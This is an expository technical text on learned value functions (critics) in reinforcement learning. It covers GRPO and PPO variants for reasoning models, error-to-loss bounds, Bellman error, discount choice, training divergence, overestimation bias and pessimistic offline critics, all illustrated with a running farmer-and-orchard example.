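Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers the model writes to the same question, so it doesn't need a value for unfinished answers. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The method then divides these differences by the spread of scores in the group. GRPO saves the memory and computing that a critic would need, and DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025. But when only the final answer is scored, every token in it receives the same credit, so a good step is treated the same as the arithmetic slip that made the answer wrong.

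In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance tried to repair the critic instead. They attribute PPO's failure on long chains of reasoning to two problems. First, the critic usually starts as a copy of a network trained to score finished answers, so its first estimates for unfinished ones are biased. Second, the final reward's influence shrinks with each step back toward the early tokens. With λ = 0.95, a common value, a correction 100 tokens later has only 0.6 per cent of its full weight, which is the foresight horizon problem in a new setting. Their method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on complete answers before updating the language model. It also uses λ = 1 for the critic, so that the final reward reaches every token at full weight, and a lower λ for the language model's updates.

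*VAPO* (2025), by Yue and colleagues at the same company, builds on these repairs and adjusts λ to the length of each answer. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it scored more than ten points higher than leading critic-free methods that started from the same base model. The method's developers reported this comparison, and it covers only 30 problems. It is evidence that a critic can be worth training for long reasoning, but weaker evidence that one usually is.

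## How much of the long-run goal is lost when the learned value is wrong?

Some error remains in the critic whatever method trains it. A wrong estimate harms the farmer only if it leads her to a bad decision. She therefore cares about the loss, which is the discounted utility the best policy would earn minus what she earns by making the greedy choice on the critic's estimates every year.

### A ceiling on the loss

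In the early 1990s, the proofs that methods such as Q-learning find the best policy covered only tables of values. It wasn't obvious that a small error in a neural network would do only a small amount of damage. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that the damage has a limit, slightly tightening a 1987 result by Bertsekas. If the value error is at most ε in every state, the loss from any starting state is at most

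2γε / (1 − γ).

The proof starts at the state where the greedy policy has its largest loss, L. The policy chooses action b there, although a is the best action, so b must look at least as good as a on the critic's estimates. Those estimates can be up to ε too low for the states that follow a and up to ε too high for the states that follow b. Each error is discounted by one step to γε, so taking b once and acting optimally afterwards loses at most 2γε. Continuing with the greedy policy instead adds a loss of at most L from the next state, which is discounted to γL. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

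Some problems reach the bound exactly. Suppose the farmer rents a shed she has no use for. Keeping it costs 1.8 a year, and she can cancel at any time for free. She should cancel at once, so the true J is 0 with or without the shed. Her critic assigns a value of 1 to having the shed and −1 to being without it, so ε = 1. With γ = 0.9, cancelling looks worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and keeping the shed looks worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. If she breaks the tie by keeping the shed, she faces the same tie every year. Paying 1.8 a year forever has a discounted cost of 1.8 / 0.1 = 18, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 18. At a rent of 1.79 she would strictly prefer to keep the shed and would lose 17.9, so a loss this large doesn't depend on a tie.

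The farmer loses so much because she repeats a small mistake. Singh and Yee interpret the bound as a loss of about twice the approximation error at every step. The bound is 2ε when γ is 0.5, 18ε when it is 0.9 and 198ε when it is 0.99, so far-sighted decision-makers need much more accurate critics. If the farmer also misjudges the immediate payoffs by up to α, the bound grows by 2α/(1−γ). For an action-dependent critic, as in Q-learning, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ), because the critic's error isn't discounted when she compares actions.

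### When every sweep adds an error

In the bound above, ε is the error of the finished critic. A critic that learns by sweeps, as in the table of orchard values, can pick up a new error in each sweep, because a neural network rarely reproduces the new values exactly. Suppose each sweep adds an error of up to ε. The next sweep multiplies the old error by at most γ and adds another ε, so the total can approach ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). Putting this total in place of ε in the first bound gives

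2γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this permits a loss of 180 instead of 18. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that the loss from this training method can come arbitrarily close to the bound, which many researchers had believed was too pessimistic. Others had already shown this for approximate policy iteration, a related method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

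The example comes from a textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis and uses a long chain of states numbered from 1. Nothing more happens in state 1. From any other state, the decision-maker can move down one state for free, or stay and pay a fee. The fee is 1.8 in state 2 (as in the shed problem), 3.42 in state 3, and close to 18 far up the chain. She should always move, so the true J is 0 everywhere. Each sweep adds an error of −1 to one state and +1 to the state above it, and the next sweep does the same one state further up. Old errors also travel up the chain, shrinking by a tenth at each step, and add to the new ones. After many sweeps, there is just one state where staying looks as good as moving. A greedy policy that breaks the tie by staying remains there forever, paying nearly 18 a step, or nearly 180 in total after discounting.

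Errors are unlikely to line up like this by chance, so the example is a poor guide to typical losses. It does show that nobody can prove a better general guarantee for the final policy. Scherrer and Lesner therefore have the decision-maker cycle through all the policies that the sweeps produced, instead of using only the last one, which improves the guarantee to 2γε/(1−γ) in the long run. This can help in the chain because the last policy stays in the wrong state but the one before it would have moved on, so someone who alternates between them pays the fee once. The result is odd because some fixed policy is always optimal in these problems, yet the best guarantee is for a policy that keeps changing.

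### Why most errors cost less

The critic's errors matter less in the orchard example than in the shed example. Suppose each of the critic's estimates can be wrong by up to ε. In the worst case, the critic undervalues the mature orchard and overvalues bare land, so that waiting looks worth 0.9 × (30 − ε) and felling looks worth 10 + 0.9ε. Waiting still looks better as long as ε is below 17/1.8, or about 9.4, so the farmer loses nothing up to that point. Just above it, she may fell the trees and lose 17. The bound for an error of that size is about 170, ten times the actual loss, because it allows for the same mistake every year, while the farmer can fell the orchard only once.

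Errors in the same direction do even less harm. A critic that overvalued all three states by 1,000 would add 900 to both options and leave the choice unchanged. If only one estimate is wrong, it can also be further off before the choice changes. After the fifth sweep in the earlier table, the estimate for the mature orchard was still 17.7 too low, but the farmer already chose correctly because the value of bare land was exact.

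In both cases only the ranking of the actions matters. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* formalizes this in a theorem for problems with two actions. The action gap in a state is the difference between the true values of the two actions, which is 17 in the young orchard. If the critic's error on each action value is less than half the gap, the greedy choice is correct, and more accuracy doesn't improve it. If the gap is tiny, the critic may well rank the actions wrongly, but choosing the wrong one then loses almost no value.

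An error of ε in the action values can cause a mistake only where the gap between the best and second-best actions is 2ε or less, and each mistake loses at most 2ε in value. Farahmand assumes that a gap between 0 and t occurs in at most a fraction ctᶻ of states, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits them, where c and z are constants that depend on the problem. Multiplying the frequency of mistakes by the loss from each gives c(2ε)¹⁺ᶻ, and another constant accounts for later steps. If z = 0, every state may have a small gap, and the bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to the error, as in Singh and Yee's bound. If z = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

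Farahmand also measured the effect in a simulated random walk along 500 states, with γ = 0.95. After k sweeps, the value error had shrunk in proportion to γᵏ, and the loss roughly in proportion to γ to the power 1.85k. At those rates, 50 sweeps reduce the value error to about 8 per cent of its starting size and the loss to about 1 per cent. The theorem explains why a controller can perform almost perfectly with a poor critic, but an engineer won't know z in advance for a new problem. The constant for later steps can also be infinite if the greedy policy can reach states that the optimal policy never visits.

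*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) bounds the loss in each state using the critic's errors on just two actions, the best one and the one chosen using the critic, plus the discounted loss that follows. Errors on any other actions in that state don't enter the bound. Which states the errors fall in also matters. For critics that assign a single value to each group of similar states, Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* shows that the guarantees improve if training weights each state by how often the resulting policy visits it.

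If only the ranking of actions matters, a system might learn the ranking without learning the values. Dayan and Singh pursue this idea in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits* and trace it to Werbos. They use advantages, a term from Leemon Baird. The advantage of an action is the total utility from taking it once and then following the current policy, minus the total from following the current policy throughout. If the farmer's policy is to wait, felling has an advantage of −17. In a maze where every move has a utility of −1, the advantages are typically −1, 0 or 1, while the magnitudes of the values run up to the longest distance to the goal. The advantages should therefore be easier for a network to represent.

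Dayan and Singh's method learns only the slopes of J, as DHP does, and reached an essentially optimal policy on a simple two-dimensional control task after four rounds of improvement. Following a policy gives the slope of J only along the policy's own path, but comparing actions requires slopes in other directions, so Dayan and Singh fill in the rest by requiring all the slopes to belong to a single smooth surface. They also point out that the method works cleanly only without a discount, because a discount brings the level of J into the equation that the slopes must satisfy.

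Adding 10 to every estimate of the orchard's J changes no decision, but it does affect learning. Because future values are discounted, the addition raises the left-hand side of the Bellman equation by 10 and the right-hand side by only 9, which leaves a Bellman error of 1 in every state.

### Bellman error as a stand-in for value error

Singh and Yee's bound depends on the value error, which engineers usually can't compute, so they often look at the Bellman error instead. For a fixed policy, the two errors have an exact relationship: the Bellman error in a state equals the value error there minus γ times the expected value error in the next state. If B is the size of the largest Bellman error in any state, it follows that

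B / (1 + γ) ≤ largest value error ≤ B / (1 − γ).

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves these limits and shows that both are attainable. Most of the value error cancels out of the Bellman error when it is the same in every state, as with the extra 10 in the orchard, but none of it cancels when its sign alternates from one state to the next. For B = 1, the largest value error lies between 0.53 and 10 at γ = 0.9, and between 0.50 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

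The upper limit also holds for the J of the best policy, and Singh and Yee use it to derive a bound that engineers can compute, 2γB/(1−γ)². But a smaller Bellman error doesn't imply a smaller loss. Suppose one critic values bare land at 20 instead of 0 and is otherwise correct. Its largest Bellman error is 2 (20 − 0.9 × 20). Felling appears to be worth 28 and waiting 27, so the farmer fells and loses 17. Another critic values the mature orchard at 60 instead of 30. Its Bellman error for the young orchard is 27 (0.9 × 60 − 27), but the farmer still waits and loses nothing.

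Random outcomes make the Bellman error hard to measure. Suppose the mature orchard's harvest is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability, and the critic correctly values the orchard at 30. The target is 33 after a good year and 27 after a bad one. Both differ from the critic's estimate by 3, so the average squared gap is 9, although the Bellman error is zero. To separate error from chance, the engineer needs either a model of the task or two independent outcomes from the same state, and logs of past experience rarely contain such pairs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) therefore states that the Bellman error cannot be estimated from logged data without further assumptions.

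Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this problem by testing critics in simulations with no randomness. They trained an expert policy for each of five standard tasks in which a simulated robot has to move, then trained critics to predict the expert's long-run utility. One training method, Bellman residual minimisation, minimises the Bellman error and can change the critic's estimates for both the current state and the next one. Fitted Q-evaluation, like HDP, adjusts only the estimate for the current state. It takes the next state's value from a copy of the critic that stays fixed between occasional updates.

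The data came either from the expert itself or from versions of the expert with added noise. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

| Source of the data | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
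| Expert | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Expert with noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Expert with noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, the critic from fitted Q-evaluation was wrong by 10 per cent of the average value, while the other critic was wrong by 63 per cent despite having a far smaller Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation had the smaller value error on every noisy dataset in all five tasks, but the two methods were much closer on data from the expert.

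Missing data explains the collapse. Suppose the farmer's records cover one year of waiting and stop before the first harvest. They require only that the young orchard be worth 0.9 times the mature one, so any pair of values in that ratio, such as 900 and 1,000, fits them perfectly. Residual minimisation can produce such a pair because it can adjust the estimate for the unseen state to fit the estimate for the seen one. Fitted Q-evaluation must estimate the unseen value from similar states, and in these tests it did so well. Its training error was no better a guide to value error than the Bellman error was.

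When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics trained by the same method on the expert's own data, lower Bellman error did accompany lower value error. An engineer can therefore use Bellman error to track a single training run of this kind, but not to choose between methods. The experiments measured value error under a fixed policy, not the utility lost by acting on the critic. The two can differ because part of the error that cancels out of the Bellman equation is an equal shift in every state, which doesn't affect decisions.

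Later papers mostly work out when the Bellman error is reliable. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) repeats the warning and cites a comparison in which the Bellman error was a poor guide unless the data came from the states that an optimal policy visits. This condition is hard to satisfy in practice, because an engineer who already had such a policy would have little need for the critic. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a repair after training, which groups states by predicted value and corrects the systematic Bellman error within each group. The repair can't separate states to which the critic gives the same value, so if healthy and diseased orchards both have an estimate of 20, they will still share an estimate afterwards.

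*Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves a more favourable bound for problems with continuous states and actions. Close to the true value function and under certain stability conditions, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the Bellman error, so halving the error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter. As a rough analogy, a farmer who uses slightly too much or too little fertiliser loses very little profit, because the profit curve is almost flat near the best amount. The theorem does not cover a critic that is still far from the true value function.

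### The discount as a source of loss

A critic can have no value error and no Bellman error for the discount factor it was trained with, and still lead to the wrong decision if that discount factor is wrong. Waiting for the orchard to mature is worth 3γ/(1−γ), which exceeds the 10 from selling the timber now only if γ is above 10/13, or about 0.77. This corresponds to an interest rate of 30 per cent, the rate at which 10 from the timber would earn 3 a year. Suppose the farmer's true discount factor is 0.9, but an engineer trains the critic with 0.7. The critic correctly learns that a mature orchard is worth 10 at 0.7, which makes waiting look worth only 7, so the farmer fells the trees. At her true discount factor, waiting was worth 27, so she loses 17.

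Whether a discount factor is wrong depends on why it was chosen. The farmer's discount factor reflects an interest rate and is part of her goal. In many engineering problems, the designer cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and includes a discount only to keep the sums finite or make learning easier. Singh and Yee warn that a policy can then fail completely even though its discounted loss is small. For example, if a robot's only reward is 1 for reaching a charging station 50 steps away, a discount factor of 0.9 makes that reward worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the station loses only that much.

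A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is optimal for every discount factor γ between that threshold and 1. In the orchard, waiting is Blackwell optimal, and the threshold is 10/13. Such a policy exists in any problem with finitely many states and actions, because there are only finitely many fixed policies to compare, and the order of any two policies' values can change only finitely many times as γ rises toward 1. After the last change, the same policy remains optimal for every larger γ below 1.

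A designer who wants the best long-run behaviour could therefore choose a γ above the threshold, but the threshold depends on the problem and is usually unknown. If the timber were worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be 100/103, or about 0.97. Setting γ very close to 1 to be safe makes errors in the critic more dangerous, because the factor in Singh and Yee's bound reaches 1,998 at γ = 0.999.

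When the model of the task is poor, planning with a discount factor that is too low can even improve the result. Suppose blight kills the orchard after each harvest with probability 0.3, but the farmer has never seen blight and leaves it out of her model. With γ = 0.9, a mature orchard is actually worth 3/(1 − 0.63), or about 8.1, so waiting is worth 7.3 and she should fell the trees. Under her model, waiting is worth 27. If she planned with γ = 0.7 instead, waiting would be worth 7 under the same model, and she would correctly fell the trees because the heavier discount happens to make up for the risk she left out.

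Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that planning with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the goal can give a better policy, even when the model's errors aren't biased in one direction. When the planner's discount factor, γ, is 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, whatever the dynamics. As γ rises, the best policy depends more on the dynamics, so more policies could be optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. When data are scarce, having more candidates increases the risk of overfitting, because chance errors are more likely to make a bad policy look best.

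Their bound on the loss has two parts. The first comes from short-sightedness and shrinks as the planning discount factor approaches the true one. The second comes from errors in the model, and it grows as the planning discount factor rises and shrinks as data accumulate. The bound is much too loose to use for choosing a planning discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.99 and a planning discount factor of 0.9, the first part alone allows a loss of 90, while the total discounted reward under any policy is at most 100.

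The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated a model of each from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best planning discount factor was no higher than about 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. They also chose the planning discount factor by cross-validation, planning on one part of the data and checking the resulting policy against the rest. This came close to the best fixed choice for each amount of data. Small random problems may favour short horizons more than a young orchard does, since the orchard earns nothing until its second year.

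With an accurate model, a shorter horizon saves computation but cannot improve the policy. The loss in policy quality depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and dynamics that limit this loss in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

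## Why can a value function drift from the utility while it is being learned?

The loss bounds take the critic's error as given. Some of that error comes from too little data or too small a network, but training itself can add more, even when U and the dynamics never change. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so an error in one estimate can become part of the target for another.

### Agreement without an anchor

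Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s scored each position by a weighted sum of features and learned the weights by playing another version of itself. According to Sutton (1988), the core of the method was to use the difference between the scores of two successive positions to correct the earlier score. The later score came from a short search ahead that assumed each side would choose its best move.

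Samuel's method resembles HDP with the utility U left out. Samuel gave no reward for winning and did not fix the scores of finished games. With no U and no discount, the Bellman equation requires only that a position have the same value as the one that follows it. A critic that scores every position at 7 therefore has zero Bellman error, but its scores can't help anyone choose a move.

Samuel saw the problem and tried to rule out useless solutions by giving one feature, piece advantage, a large weight that training could not change. Piece advantage compares the number of pieces on each side and counts kings for more. It is closely correlated with winning in checkers, so the fixed weight also tied the scores loosely to the real goal. But training could still change the other weights until they cancelled the fixed one. If the fixed term added 10 points for each extra piece, a combination of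 other features that subtracted 10 points per extra piece would make all the scores equal again.

Samuel's program sometimes got worse during long runs of self-play. He got it improving again by setting its largest weight back to zero. He thought this freed the program from a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. Another possibility is that its scores for different positions had come to agree with one another but no longer reflected the chance of winning. His observations fit both explanations. The program still became a better-than-average player, so scores that aren't tied to game results may drift, but they don't always.

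The usual fix is to put the utility, U, back into the training signal. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, learned in much the same way as Samuel's checkers program but received a reward for winning. Its first version had almost no built-in knowledge of backgammon strategy, yet after about 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as the best earlier programs. TD-Gammon also used a neural network, played a different game and ran on much faster computers, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

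A discount alone doesn't tie the value function to the utility. If the farmer left every harvest out of her records, a constant value c for the mature orchard would have to equal 0.9c, so c would be 0, which is as useless as the 7 that the discount rules out.

Even when U is correct, the learned value of a state can be wrong if the data don't connect that state to U. For example, orchard records that stop before the first harvest can't be used to correct the estimated value of a mature orchard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows how such an error can spread in a small model of when to replace an engine. One estimate that the data don't cover is 10 too high, which makes the other three wrong by between 7.36 and 9.00, even though those three satisfy their Bellman equations exactly.

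### Estimates that grow without limit

Drift can also grow without limit. Suppose the farmer grows ornamental trees that she can never sell, so their true value is 0. Her critic estimates a tree's value as w times its height in metres. The trees grow from one metre to two in their first year, and she has records of only that year.

If w starts at 10, the critic values a one-metre tree at 10 and a two-metre tree at 20. The HDP target for the small tree is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is 8 above the estimate. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 10.8. But the same weight sets the value of the taller tree, which is now 21.6, so the target has risen too. Every update does the same:

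w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w.

The trees are worth nothing, but their estimated values grow by 8 per cent with each update, or about tenfold every 30 updates. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised this two-state case. A smaller step size only slows the growth, and the weight diverges for any discount factor above 0.5.

A table of values would avoid this problem because changing the estimate for the small tree would not affect the estimate for the tall tree, so the small tree's estimate would rise to 18 and stop. Complete records would also help. If the farmer clears the trees at the end of the second year and records that they brought in nothing, an update on that record multiplies w by 0.6. One update on each year's record then multiplies w by about 0.65 overall, and the estimates shrink towards zero.

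The instability requires three conditions together, which researchers call the deadly triad: function approximation (here, a single weight shared by two states), bootstrapping, and off-policy training, which means training on a different mix of states from the one the policy would produce. Engineers can avoid the instability by giving up any one of the three.

The drift requires neither chance nor ignorance of the dynamics. In a longer version of the example, two-metre trees stop growing, and each year 5 per cent of them die. A planner who knows all this refits w in every sweep to match the targets for both heights as closely as possible. If the planner weights both heights equally, w still grows by 4.4 per cent a sweep. But a tree spends one year at one metre and an average of 20 years at two metres. If the planner weights the heights in that proportion, each sweep multiplies w by 0.87 and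 the estimates converge to the true values.

Leemon Baird found a similar case with seven states and eight weights. The critic has more than enough weights to represent the true values, which are all zero, but its weights grow without limit when training updates every state equally often. They converge if training updates each state as often as the policy visits it.

Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training are each hard to give up. Large problems need function approximation. Without bootstrapping, the system has to store long runs of experience and usually learns more slowly. Without off-policy training, it can't reuse old data from other policies. Many systems therefore keep all three and take their targets from an occasionally updated copy of the critic, as fitted Q-evaluation does. This makes the targets steadier but doesn't always break the loop. In the first tree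 example, a critic that fully fits its target before each new copy still multiplies w by 1.8 every time. Adding capacity doesn't fix this either, and the same economics survey reports that larger networks diverge more often than smaller ones, contrary to the usual expectation.

### Stable training or correct answers

Werbos's 1998 paper *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* sets two tests for the rule that trains an ADP critic, with the policy fixed and the plant linear. First, if the critic's weights are already correct, training should on average leave them unchanged, even when the plant is noisy. Second, there should be a quadratic measure of the weight errors that no training example can increase.

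The second test is severe because it covers every possible selection of examples. Werbos compares such training to growing up on "a movie made by a devil". Each scene shows a real step from one state to the next, but the devil chooses and orders the scenes to do as much harm as possible. The farmer's tree records are an example of such a selection because they repeat the first year forever and never include the second.

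HDP, DHP and GDHP pass the first test but fail the second for almost all plants. The main exceptions are plants in which any two state variables influence each other exactly equally, which is rare in practice. Werbos also examined versions of these designs that adjust both sides of the Bellman equation, as Bellman residual minimisation does. These versions pass the second test when there is no noise, but they fail the first test when there is noise.

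Noise can lead residual minimisation to the wrong values. Suppose a vineyard's crop is worth 20 after a mild spring and 0 after a frost, each with probability one half. Ignoring the discount, the vineyard is worth 10 before spring. With these correct values, the estimate changes by 10 in spring whatever the weather, so the squared gaps total 100 on average. If the critic instead assigns the vineyard a value of 15 after a mild spring and 5 after a frost, each gap of 10 becomes two gaps of 5, one in spring and one at the sale, and the average total of the squared gaps falls to 50. Residual minimisation therefore settles on 15 and 5 instead of the correct 20 and 0.

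HDP avoids this mistake because it adjusts only the earlier estimate. It learns 20 and 0 from the sales, then 10 from their average. But treating the target as fixed also makes HDP unstable, because changing any weight the two estimates share moves the target too. Werbos calls this a moving-target problem. Minimising the whole gap accounts for this movement but gives a different answer when outcomes are random.

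Werbos proposes new designs meant to pass both tests, but he warns that the second is far stricter than practice requires, since animals learn without an adversary choosing their experience. He also suggests that a high interest rate can stabilise HDP in some situations. In the tree example, a discount factor below 0.5 would do so, but it would make the farmer very short-sighted.

### A policy that moves the target

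Werbos's tests hold the policy fixed. In a working controller, the policy changes along with the critic, which can cause instability in another way. *An Equivalence between Adaptive Dynamic Programming with a Critic and Backpropagation Through Time* (Fairbank, Alonso and Prokhorov, 2013) gives a task simple enough to solve by hand. A controller starts at position 0 and makes two moves of any size. Each move adds a penalty equal to a small constant times the square of the move, and the final position adds a penalty equal to its own square. The best plan is to stay at 0, which gives a total penalty of zero.

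The controller always makes the greedy move, and DHP trains the critic to estimate the slopes of J. The critic has two adjustable weights, and the correct value of both is zero. Near zero, each DHP update is the step size times a fixed matrix times the current weights. For one choice of constants, the matrix has eigenvalues 45 ± 45.22i. Because the real part is positive, the weights spiral outwards from any starting point except zero, however small the step size. At the step size of one millionth used in the experiment, they grow tenfold about every 51,000 updates.

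The rule diverges when both of the critic's weights affect both steps of the task, as the weights of a neural network usually do. With the same constants, it converges if each weight sets the slope for just one step.

Fairbank and colleagues also tried a version of DHP that doesn't bootstrap, because it takes its targets from the whole run. It diverged too, with different constants, even though it trained only on states that its own policy visited. It therefore lacked two parts of the deadly triad, bootstrapping and off-policy training. The target still moved because every change to the critic changed the greedy policy, which changed the slopes that the critic was supposed to learn.

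One fix for divergence is to weight the correction at each step by a matrix that depends on how the critic's slopes affect the greedy action. With targets from the whole run, the update then becomes identical to backpropagation through time, which follows the slope of the actual total cost. Training therefore converges if that cost varies smoothly and the steps are small enough. Ordinary DHP still diverges with the same matrix. These examples were constructed, and DHP has controlled many simulated plants successfully, so they are evidence that no general guarantee exists, not that failure is common.

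### Choosing the highest estimate

A critic's estimates can also drift upwards without exploding. Suppose the farmer can plant any of ten apple varieties, each truly worth 30. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages 31.54, because the variety that looks best is usually one that the critic overvalues. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

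Q-learning uses the highest estimate as the value of the next state, so the target for the year before is too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4. If the farmer faces a similar choice every year and the errors stay the same size, the excess grows to 0.9 × 1.54 / 0.1, or about 14, for an orchard worth 30.

The excess can change decisions because it depends on the choices available and so isn't the same everywhere. Suppose another field suits only one variety, worth 31. The field with ten options looks worth 31.54 on average, so it will often rank higher even though it is worth 1 less.

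The excess is largest when the options are nearly equal. In the engine problem, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* considers two actions whose true values differ by 0.231. If the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the bias in the maximum is only 0.00001. At a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.18, more than three quarters of the difference between the actions. Choosing wrongly between nearly equal actions loses little value at the time, as Farahmand's theorem shows. But bootstrapping can pass the inflated value back to an earlier choice where a mistake would lose more.

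Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) uses two critics with separate training data. One critic picks the variety that looks best, and the other estimates its value. Because the second critic's errors are independent of the choice, its estimate for the chosen variety averages 30. When the varieties differ in value, the first critic sometimes picks a poor one, so the method can underestimate the best value.

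Neural networks made the problem more visible. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games, often overestimated how well it would do. In 2016 van Hasselt and two colleagues at DeepMind introduced Double DQN, which reduces this error by having the current network pick the action and an older copy evaluate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some error remains in the estimates, and that the result still depends on how good the older copy is.

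For continuous actions, the best-known fix for overestimation is TD3, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the target. If one critic overestimates the value of the chosen action and the other is unbiased, the lower estimate can't be too high on average. *ADDQ* (2025) describes overestimation as more severe in MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies, than in Atari games. In MuJoCo, using two critics is not enough on its own, and taking the lower estimate greatly improves performance.

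The older copy of the network in Double DQN makes many of the same mistakes as the current one, so the bias persists. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured this bias by comparing predicted totals with the totals the program then collected. Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method trains two value functions that evaluate each other's choices. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored better in 47, and its typical score was 31 per cent higher.

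Reducing overestimation further did not make the program play better. In the main version, the two value functions share most of a network, which makes their errors more alike but also lets each benefit from what the other learns. With separate networks, overestimation fell sharply and often turned into underestimation, but the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23 per cent. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and hurt performance badly. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or harm, depending on the situation.

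These networks were of standard size, and the evidence on larger ones is less direct. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), critics with 33 million and 139 million weights performed much worse than smaller ones in most of the designs tested. The drop was largest in networks without residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. More advanced designs stayed stable at these sizes when trained with a method that changes which connections are active. The paper also cites earlier findings that layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, reduces overestimation. The drop was in task scores, which can fall for several reasons, so these results show that size alone doesn't make a critic reliable but not how much of the maximisation bias remains in a large, well-designed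 one.

### When the policy exploits the critic

With ten varieties to choose from, the farmer has ten value estimates that could be wrong. An Action network that chooses a continuous quantity has infinitely many possible actions, and training pushes it towards the one with the highest estimate from the critic, even if that estimate is too high.

Suppose the farmer is deciding how many bags of fertiliser to use. Her records cover only one, two and three bags, which gave values of 14, 21 and 26. The true value is 30 minus the square of the distance from five bags, but her critic fits a straight line. The last column comes from a more cautious critic, which subtracts 10 for every bag beyond the recorded range.

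| Bags | True value | Critic's estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 21 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 26 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 30 | 38.3 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 68.3 | −1.7 |

On the recorded amounts, the ordinary critic is never wrong by more than 0.7. But an Action network trained on it will output the maximum of ten bags, where the critic is wrong by 63. Testing the critic on more records like the old ones would not reveal this error, because the policy leaves the region where the critic was accurate.

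A farmer who can experiment will discover the mistake when she uses ten bags and ends up with 5 instead of 68, and the critic will learn from the result. A system that learns only from fixed records never runs that trial. Bootstrapping then spreads the uncorrected error to the previous year's target, which becomes 0.9 × 68.3, or about 61, when the best possible figure is 27.

Even unlimited data would not remove every error of this kind. In 2018 Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier described delusional bias, which arises when Q-learning combines choices that no single setting of the critic's weights can produce. Suppose the critic's form forces it to rate the same action higher every year, either spraying the trees or leaving them alone. Spraying in the first year only is worth 10, never spraying is worth 5 and spraying in both years is worth 2. While the critic rates leaving the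 trees alone higher, its target for spraying this year is calculated as if the farmer won't spray next year, so the target is 10. Training on that target shifts the critic towards spraying in both years, and the farmer gets 2 when she could have had 5. Computing targets only from combinations of choices that the critic can make together avoids this error, but requires keeping track of those combinations during training.

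The usual fix for unfamiliar actions is a pessimistic critic like the one in the last column. With it, the farmer chooses three bags and gets 26. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, describes two common forms. One takes the lowest estimate from two or more critics, as TD3 does, on the assumption that their estimates will differ for actions that the data don't cover. The other, conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data.

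A pessimistic critic no longer estimates J. It values five bags at 18 when they are worth 30, and the farmer's resulting choice is worth 4 less than the best one. That loss is much smaller than the 25 she would lose by using ten bags. *A Tutorial* describes the same trade-off, in which the penalty can distort the estimated values considerably and still give a policy with a guaranteed level of performance. The estimates would mislead anyone who used them as forecasts, for example to decide whether the orchard is worth buying.

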